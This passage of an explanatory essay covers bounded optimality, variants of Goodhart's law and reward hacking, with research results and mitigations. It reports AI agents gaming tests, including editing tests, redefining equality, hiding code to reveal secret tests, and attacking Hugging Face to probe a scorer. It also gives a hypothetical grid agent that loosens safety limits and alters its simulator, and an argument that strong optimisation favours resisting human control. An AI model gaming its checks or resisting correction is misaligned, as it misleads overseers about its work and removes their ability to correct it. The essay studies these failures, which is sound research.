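With a best route worth 50 deliveries, the gain from examining another is about 1.67, so the program should continue. At 56 the gain is only about 0.27, which is less than the loss from the delay. The gain and the loss are equal at 54, so 54 is the best aspiration level. On average, the program then examines five routes and makes 54 deliveries after subtracting those lost to the delay, compared with 44.4 if it had taken the first route. On a computer four times as fast, working out each route would lose 0.15 deliveries, and the best aspiration level would rise to 57.

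The *value of computation* is the average gain from a further calculation, minus the value of the resources it uses. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 defined a kind of rationality that takes into account the resources used in deliberating.

But working out the value of a computation takes time too. The clinic's program has to estimate how much routes vary and how much a delay matters. It could first calculate whether those estimates are worth the time, then whether that calculation is, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian say that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original decision. Engineers usually stop the regress with a simple rule, such as a limit on how far ahead a chess program searches, but they have no proof that the rule is the best one.

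### Judging the program instead of the act

Russell and Subramanian propose asking which program is best, not which act. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that its machine can run would do better on average in the same environment. In symbols, the best program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E),$$

where 𝓛 with the subscript *M* is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on that machine in environment *E*.

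Suppose one morning in ten has roadworks and the clinic can choose between three programs. The table shows how many deliveries the van makes with each.

| Program | Ordinary morning | Morning with roadworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a fixed rule | 50 | 20 | **47** |
| Search for a route every morning | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Check for roadworks, then search only if there are some | 47 | 41 | 46.4 |

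If the machine can run only these three programs, the fixed rule is bounded-optimal. On a morning with roadworks, the rule sends the van on a poor route, and a search would have delivered 24 more parcels. But a program can detect roadworks only by checking every morning, which means three fewer deliveries each time. If the check meant only two fewer, the third program would average 47.4 deliveries and become the best choice.

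This ends the regress for the program, which follows its instructions without first computing whether to. The designers still have to find the program, but they can do so once, before the van needs a route. Russell and Subramanian proved that this is possible for a simple class of machines, using automated mail sorting as their example. Training also does most of the computation before the finished policy has to act, but without such a proof.

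The designers also need to know the environment, because the program that was best last year may no longer be best after the traffic changes. If roadworks occurred on two mornings in ten, the fixed rule would average 44 and the program that checks first would average 45.8.

### Which limits shrink

The computation that language models use to reason before they answer is becoming cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite a study which found that the price of reaching a fixed score on reasoning, maths and science tests fell about 13-fold a year, partly because suppliers compete. Cheaper computation lets a system examine more options before the cost outweighs the gain, and better training helps it guess which options are worth examining. The limits imposed by cost and poor rules of thumb should therefore keep shrinking, although Genewein and colleagues still list robust planning among the weaknesses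 of today's models.

More computation doesn't always help when other agents have it too. Russell and Subramanian describe a result about two players who play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. If both have unlimited computation, the only stable outcome is for both to defect in every round. If each player's memory is small enough relative to the number of rounds, there is a stable outcome in which they mostly cooperate and both do better.

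Some limits remain however fast the computer is. An undecidable problem is still undecidable, and exhaustive search still takes ten times as long for each added step. More computation also can't make up for missing observations. Genewein and colleagues expect even a superintelligent system to face this last limit, and to have to wait for the results of experiments it can't simulate accurately. Similarly, a clinic may have to wait until winter to learn how a new route holds up in winter conditions.

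## Why optimising a slightly wrong objective can make things worse

Faster search and better predictions help a program find the option that scores highest on its objective. If the objective is a misspecified proxy, that option may be worse than the one a weaker program would have chosen. The clinic's program lost the urgent parcels by maximising total deliveries. Depending on how a proxy differs from the true objective, the loss can be far greater than this or hardly anything.

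### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

The *regressional* version arises because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for whatever else raises the score. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

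In the *extremal* version, the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its highest readings go with more damage than you would expect from its ordinary readings.

The *causal* version occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) imagine that longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A language model that learns to write longer answers will score higher without becoming more informative.

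The *adversarial* version involves another agent with goals of its own. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

These mechanisms often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant think the regressional version is the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. They expect the extremal version to be harder to anticipate, since a system may change its behaviour sharply as it becomes more powerful.

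### When the error is ordinary noise

The simplest regressional case shows how much a program gains from a noisy proxy. Suppose each option has a true value *V* and a proxy score *M* = *V* + *X*, where the error *X* is independent of *V* and both are normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true value of an option that scores *m* follows in three steps.

1. Choose a number *k* that makes *V* − *kM* uncorrelated with *M*. The covariance of the two is var(*V*) − *k*[var(*V*) + var(*X*)], which is zero when *k* = var(*V*) / [var(*V*) + var(*X*)].
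2. Because *V* and *M* are jointly normal, being uncorrelated makes *V* − *kM* independent of *M*.
3. Learning that *M* = *m* therefore leaves the average of *V* − *kM* at zero, so the average of *V* is *km*.

$$E[V \mid M=m] \;=\; m\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(V)}{\mathrm{var}(V)+\mathrm{var}(X)}$$

Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse uses the same fraction. If the true values have variance 1 and the errors have variance 3, the fraction is one quarter. An option that scores 4 is worth 1 on average, and one that scores 20 is worth 5. The program overestimates both by a factor of four, but it still does better by choosing the option with the higher score. With noise of this kind, searching harder for a high proxy score always raises the expected true value.

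### When rare errors are enormous

In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as *x* grows. Extreme values are rare, but much less rare than under a normal distribution. Suppose the true values are still normal with variance 1, but the errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and also has variance 3.

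| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The heavy-tailed proxy is the better guide at a score of 2, because most of its errors are small, but it is nearly useless at a score of 20. About one option in 3.5 million has a true value of 5 or more, whereas about one in 7,000 has an error of 20 or more, so an option that scores 20 is almost always an ordinary one with a huge error.

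*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for a program that accepts only options above some proxy score. As the program raises that threshold, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options if the proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If instead the error's tail thins out fast enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

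They were mainly interested in language models, which developers often train to score highly on a learned estimate of human preferences. Training usually includes a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities are from the original model's. Suppose the trained model behaves like the original except that it gives an answer scoring above 1,000 once in every 1,000 replies. This adds roughly 1 or more to its average score. If the original model's chance of exceeding a score *t* is *t*⁻³, the divergence is only about 0.013. Giving an answer scoring above a million once in a million replies adds as much to the average, but the divergence drops to about 0.00003. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to discourage this behaviour. If the original chance is instead *e*⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence stays close to 1 in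 both cases and the penalty works.

In the heavy-tailed column of the table, options also get worse on average as their scores rise above about 4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found such a negative correlation among top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the strong regime and add that in its worst cases the expected true value falls without limit. In their weak regime, the correlation among top scores fades to zero, and in their benign regime, where the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful.

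Independent noise can't produce a fall that deep. A high score is then still evidence, however weak, of a high true value, so accepting only high scorers can't push the expected true value below the average of all options. The program can do worse than picking at random only if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and they give an example that shows how much this matters. The true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. An excellent option's score therefore equals its true value, but nearly every score of 10 comes from a mediocre option with a large error. The gain disappears at high scores even though no error is heavy-tailed and the errors average zero at every true value.

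Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't tell in advance which regime they are in, because they would need to know the tail of the gap between the proxy and a true goal that nobody can write down. This is convincing. They also consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but being unable to measure a tail is no evidence that it is heavy. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Designers can also cap the proxy so that no rare error earns an enormous score, although a cap can introduce a new mistake. For example, a trading program with capped rewards can score a ruinous loss the same as a large one.

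### When the objective leaves something out

An objective can also be wrong because it omits something people value, even if it contains no noise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, expect such omissions to be routine and compare them to gaps in contracts. Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every circumstance, some terms cost too much to enforce, and new information arrives after the parties have signed. Designers of AI systems face similar obstacles, including limits on which rewards they can build into a learning system.

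*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources in which people value *L* attributes but the proxy covers only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely drives overall utility arbitrarily low.

For example, suppose the clinic has 100 hours of staff time a week to divide between deliveries and maintaining the van. The true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of delivery hours and maintenance hours, and the proxy counts only delivery hours.

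| Delivery hours (the proxy) | Maintenance hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Raising the proxy helps at first, because the clinic starts with too few deliveries. Beyond 50 hours, the harm from neglecting the van outweighs the benefit to patients. In the last row, the proxy rises by only about 1%, but the true value falls by more than all the earlier losses combined. As maintenance approaches zero, the true value falls towards minus infinity.

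The outcome is this bad only because deliveries and maintenance compete for the same hours and neglecting maintenance can do unlimited harm. If maintenance had separate staff, extra deliveries would never reduce it. If the true value were the sum of the two square roots, it would fall from a peak of 14.1 to no lower than 10, compared with 13.4 at the start. So whether leaving something out of the objective ruins the result depends on what it competes with and how badly people need it.

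### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. This applies whether the proxy is noisy or leaves something out. The clinic's move from plan A to plan B is such a switch. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when this happens, language models learn to look good to the evaluator without doing what the developers wanted, and rarely fail completely.

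A proxy can rank every option correctly and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose three routes have true values of 0, 9 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 10. The order is the same, but the proxy greatly undervalues the middle route. Tossing a coin between the best and worst routes has an expected value of 5 on both measures. A program that switches from the middle route to the coin toss hacks the proxy, raising the expected proxy score from 1 to 5 while lowering the expected true value from 9 to 5.

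If the program can mix the routes in any proportions, the proxy cannot be hacked only when the differences between the routes' proxy scores are proportional to the differences between their true scores, or when one of the two scores is the same for every route. Hardly any practical proxy meets this condition. So if a proxy is hackable, some harmful switch exists, but the program may not find it, and it may not do much damage.

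### How much a safe objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer and an agent, and argue that the damage tends to be catastrophic if the agent is sufficiently capable.

1. The designer has a true reward function *r\**, which gives every outcome a number from −1 to 1.
2. The designer passes on some information about *r\**, and a proxy reward function *r̂* results from it. This happens once, before the agent learns about its environment.
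3. The agent learns exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome.
4. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Both reward functions score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, so Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. Imitating people's actions would be a different kind of objective.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The *contemporary value*, *V₀*, is the best expected true reward that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which achieves nothing but does little harm. The *primordial value*, *V̄*, is the expected true reward when the agent knows its environment but maximises a reward function that contains no information about what the designer wants.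 If such functions lead to different expected true rewards, *V̄* is the highest of them. A superintelligent robot with such an objective might rearrange the world to satisfy an arbitrary formula.

Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where *V̄* is close to zero and *V₀* is well above it. They set a safety threshold, *V†*, anywhere from *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 to *V₀*, where *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward that the unrelated objective produces. They call an expected true reward below *V†* catastrophic. A modest decline can therefore count as catastrophic if the threshold is close to *V₀*, but only a near-total loss does if the threshold is low.

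They illustrate the idea with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. An agent that changed the code at random would struggle to get a change accepted. Suppose instead that a highly capable agent maximises a proxy that rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The proxy improves, but the risk of a disastrous blackout grows.

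Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay at or above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right),\qquad D(a\,\|\,b)=a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The left-hand side is the *mutual information* between the two reward functions, in bits. A fixed-length message from the designer must be at least that many bits long. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an event with probability *a* and one with probability *b*. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. *p* is the highest attainability of any outcome.

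The theorem applies only when the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and what the designer wants is independent of what the environment makes possible.

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a simplified case. Suppose each outcome is randomly assigned one of a million labels, and the agent will be able to reach only the outcomes with one particular label, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The agent will take whichever reachable outcome the proxy ranks highest, so for every label, the proxy must rank a good outcome above the others with that label. Doing this for each label takes some information, and since the rankings for different labels are unrelated, the amounts add up.

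### From 300 kilobytes to millions of terabytes

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline term *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.01, and *p* is one in a million. Then

$$D(0.5\,\|\,0.01)=0.5\log_2 50+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33,$$

and multiplying by a million gives about 2.33 million bits, or 291 kilobytes. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a designer who taught the agent this way would need at least 2.3 million answers. At one every ten seconds, ten people working full time could give them in about four months. This is only a lower bound, and the agent might need much more, but the bound itself is far from prohibitive.

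Marklund and colleagues reach very different figures for their coding agent, suggesting that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome, meaning a full future history of prompts, data and logs. Few of these outcomes will be attainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan that lists perhaps millions or billions of them, which would take millions or billions of terabytes.

The calculation above also multiplies by a million alternatives, so the difference must come from the amount each alternative contributes. With the threshold still at 0.5, that amount depends on the baseline term.

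| Baseline term | Bits for each alternative | Total for a million alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 291 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 8.97 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 | 21 megabytes |
| 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion | 8 trillion | 1 million terabytes |

The last baseline, written as a decimal, has nearly five trillion zeros after the point before its first nonzero digit. It is justified only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The length of an outcome's description doesn't establish this, because the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one history in a million were safe, picking out a safe one would take about 20 bits, even if writing it down in full took terabytes.

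The claim that safe outcomes are extremely rare has some merit. Nearly all terabyte-long strings of data are meaningless, and no working power grid would ever produce them. But ruling those out requires knowledge of how the world works, which the agent in this model already has. The designer only has to supply what separates good outcomes from bad ones among those the agent could bring about. Safe outcomes may be rare among these too, since a powerful agent could reach many strange futures, but nobody has measured how rare.

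### If one outcome tells us about another

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent. Two futures would then have unrelated values even if they differed only in which of two identical vans delivered a parcel, and someone who learned that the first was good would know nothing about the second. In practice, people and reward models constantly generalise from one outcome to similar ones.

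Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes are sorted into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards for different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but *p* now refers to the most attainable group instead of the most attainable outcome. They argue that this may not help much, because if each policy leads to one outcome with certainty, and similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, then a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

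That depends on a strong assumption about the groups. Suppose a group has a million members, each attainable in one environment in a million.

| How attainability varies within a group | Chance of reaching the group | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| All members are attainable together or not at all | One in a million | 2.33 million bits |
| Each member is attainable independently of the rest | About 63% | 3.7 bits |

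The truth probably lies between these extremes. If two futures differ in only one log entry, usually either both are attainable or neither is. But a broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt" contains many ways to succeed, and one may work where another fails. A designer who can describe such a group clearly has much less to specify. The description must still have no loopholes, and this theorem doesn't measure how much detail that requires.

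The assumption that the designer's wishes are independent of what is possible is also doubtful. People have long arranged the world to suit themselves, so an agent can learn something about their preferences from the current state of the world.

### If the designer can change the objective

In the simplified case, most of the information is in lists that the agent never uses. The designer has to rank outcomes under a million labels only because the objective is fixed before anyone knows which label will matter. If the designer could wait until the agent had found out which one does, one list would be enough, and the bound would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

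Marklund and colleagues agree that continually updating the objective should do better than fixing it in advance. The designer can comment on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave the question of when this prevents catastrophe to future research. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that a designer who updates the proxy over time can reach better results. In the maintenance example, a manager who notices the neglected van at 90 hours can add maintenance to the objective before the true value collapses.

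Updating the objective works only if someone notices the problem while there is still time to act. A manager who corrects the objective after an irreversible blackout can't undo the damage. The agent must also accept the correction. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation favours resistance to human control, because restrictions on a system remove some of its highest-scoring strategies. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to find them all in advance.

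### Why limited capability can help

Under the conditions of the main theorem, an agent that acts at random is safe, and the danger comes from competence. Marklund and colleagues therefore ask what happens if the agent optimises the proxy less strongly. They start from the policies that do best without any information and choose among these at random. The agent may then shift its probabilities towards policies with a higher proxy reward, but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting mixture. It maximises

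$$\lambda \times \text{expected proxy reward} \;-\; \text{divergence from the starting mixture},$$

where *λ* is the optimisation pressure. At *λ* = 0 the agent keeps the starting mixture and earns *V₀*. As *λ* grows, it behaves more and more like a full maximiser among those policies.

Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some positive *λ* give an expected true reward above *V₀*. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that there is some chance the starting policies differ in how well they do in the actual environment.

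Their proof builds the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number *η* and adding independent normal noise. The noise has no effect on average when the agent first begins to shift its probabilities, but the trace of the true reward does. At *λ* = 0, the expected true reward rises at the rate

$$\eta \times \text{average variance of true value among the starting policies}.$$

The guaranteed improvement may be tiny. If *η* is 0.1 and the variance is 0.01, a small increase in pressure raises the expected true reward by about 0.001 times that increase. The theorem also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that every proxy a designer might write is suitable. Optimising one that pointed away from the true objective would do harm from the first step.

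Real systems fall short of full maximisation. Maier and colleagues attribute this to networks that can represent only some policies, limited data, and training that stops before finding the best settings. These limits may prevent the worst results of maximising the proxy, but they also mean that the system may pursue something other than the proxy, which adds a second gap between its behaviour and what the designers wanted. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so it may not be optimising an explicit objective when people use it. Their main theorem therefore doesn't settle whether such systems are safe.

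Designers who want to limit optimisation also have to decide how much to allow. In the maintenance example, the best stopping point is 50 delivery hours, but the proxy keeps rising smoothly past it, so a manager who sees only the delivery count can't tell that the true value has begun to fall.

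## Observed cases of reward hacking and ways to limit it

A well-known early case of reward hacking comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to score by circling in a lagoon and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

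DeepMind (2020) calls such points a *shaping reward*, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*, meaning that the designer gives each position a number and rewards each move by the change in that number. A boat that circles back to where it started then gains as much as it loses, ignoring any discount for delay. If the game had given points for progress along the course and deducted the same amount for going back, circling in the lagoon would have earned the boat no net points.

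### Proxy scores and gold scores

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true quality of a system's answers changes as the system gets better at scoring well on a proxy. The proxy was a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Having people judge the answers is expensive, so they replaced human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model.

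1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers and marked the better one in each. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's verdicts.
3. They optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score, and recorded the gold score as they went.

They optimised with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, where the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

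With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling it followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. For example, suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. The peak is then at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers, and the gold score there is 0.8. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers lowers it to 0.53, although the proxy rates the chosen answers more highly. The researchers proposed this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

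If the proxy's errors were independent normal noise, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal version of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Larger proxy models and more comparisons both improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

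The experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, which is itself an imperfect stand-in for people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall when developers trained a language model directly on people's preferences, without a reward model.

### Coding agents that pass the tests

Developers now often train and evaluate coding agents with automatic tests, which check whether a program gives the right output. The tests are a proxy for the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the tests contradict the task and measures how often agents satisfy the tests instead of the task.

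ImpossibleBench takes problems from two established sets: LiveCodeBench, which has short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, which has bugs in real software. It changes the tests so that no correct program can pass. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test requires it to report that 7 isn't prime. An agent can pass by adding a line that returns "false" for 7. Any program that passes violates the instructions, so nobody has to judge what the agent intended.

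In the main experiments, agents were instructed to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to work around it. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, which was also forbidden. Others redefined equality so that any output would match the expected one, or counted how often a test had called the function and changed the output accordingly.

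These rates show how often agents cheat when they can't pass the tests honestly but could still stop and report the problem. This situation is realistic, since developers do sometimes write faulty tests. But an honest solution usually exists in ordinary work, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat there.

### How cheating distorts measurement

Reward hacking also makes a system's capability hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated cheating (METR, 2026).

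| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its draft submissions to reveal secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

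METR usually counts cheating as failure, but that may understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement. A non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's post, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

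### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than at getting the answers.

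Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the software flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. They therefore looked for a general way to make the scorer pass them. METR understands that OpenAI had never put this check in place, so the answers alone would have been enough.

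So the agents' aim was closer to "get a passing score" than to "complete the task" or "obtain the answer". This fits the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which models changed their behaviour to suit whatever they believed the grader rewarded. It fits poorly with Turner's prediction that trained systems mostly won't pursue reward, although the incident occurred in an unusual setting and one of the models was an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

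The evidence about motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning and messages. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that these readers were often unreliable and that the data missed a small part of the relevant activity.

### Whether more capable systems do it more

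Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Later results show no simple trend either. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four newer models on ImpossibleBench, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking by coding agents, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time.

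Their own test used 89 coding tasks, with a folder of reference solutions and test files left where the agent could find it. Software recorded every time an agent opened one of these files. Across all the models tested, hacking was more common on harder tasks. Of the four models, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, hacked most often on this test and least often on ImpossibleBench, so a model's rate of hacking doesn't seem to carry over from one kind of task to another. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found similar variation. Most runs of one task were flagged for hacking, but no agent hacked on a set of competition maths problems.

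In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) present what looks like evidence that more capable models reward hack less. They gave agents 30 large programming jobs, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined them. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

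That measure also counts unintentional failures. A weak model may build a database whose features work separately but not together because it doesn't know how to connect them. Other cases were plainly deliberate, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up stored outputs for the test inputs. Because the measure includes both, a smaller gap for strong models may mostly reflect better programming. Even the strongest models had some gap, and the worst gaps tended to be larger on larger jobs. Giving agents more steps to search for a solution didn't reliably close the gap.

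Reward hacking seems to depend on training as well as capability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and exploited none of the loopholes, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited them in 13.9% of cases. Developers made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a rate of only 0.6% for V3. This suggests that the reinforcement learning increased the hacking, though the comparison covers only one pair of models. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between different models.

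The most likely explanation is that a stronger model can complete more tasks honestly, so it has fewer occasions to cheat, but is also better at finding a loophole when it gets stuck. Whether it uses the loophole depends on how developers trained it and what they told it to do. A falling rate of detected reward hacking wouldn't necessarily mean that models were cheating less. METR finds the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because evaluators could detect it, and says it might worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it.

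### Warnings and closed loopholes

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. The table shows how often agents in Roth and colleagues' experiment opened the planted solutions or tests.

| Model | No warning | General warning about possible loopholes | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
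| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column may overstate the problem. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't explicitly forbid reading them. On one task, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it. The middle column is more informative, because designers can always ask an agent to avoid loopholes but can't name one they haven't found. The general warning cut the rate by about half for four of the models. Even a specific ban could be read narrowly, as when GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that the instruction forbade reading the files but not running them.

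In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, replacing loose instructions with strict ones reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved their performance, though they could still cheat in other ways.

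These measures work best against loopholes that somebody has thought of. Other proposals try to limit the damage from loopholes that nobody has.

### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

One proposal for limiting reward hacking is to optimise less. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks an action at random from the best fraction *q* of ordinary behaviour, as ranked by the proxy. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, illustrates the danger of full maximisation in its announcement *New paper* (2015) with a program that tries to make money on the stock market, even if this causes a crash.

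A quantilizer limits this danger even if the designers can't describe a crash. Let *D(a)* be the probability of action *a* under ordinary behaviour, such as that of experienced human traders, and let *h(a)* ≥ 0 be the harm that action does.

1. The program ranks the actions by their proxy score and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total probability under *D* reaches *q*.
2. It picks one of them at random, in proportion to how common each is under *D*. To make the probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by *q*.
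3. Its probability *Q(a)* of taking any action is therefore at most *D(a)*/*q*. For the actions it has discarded, the probability is zero.
4. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

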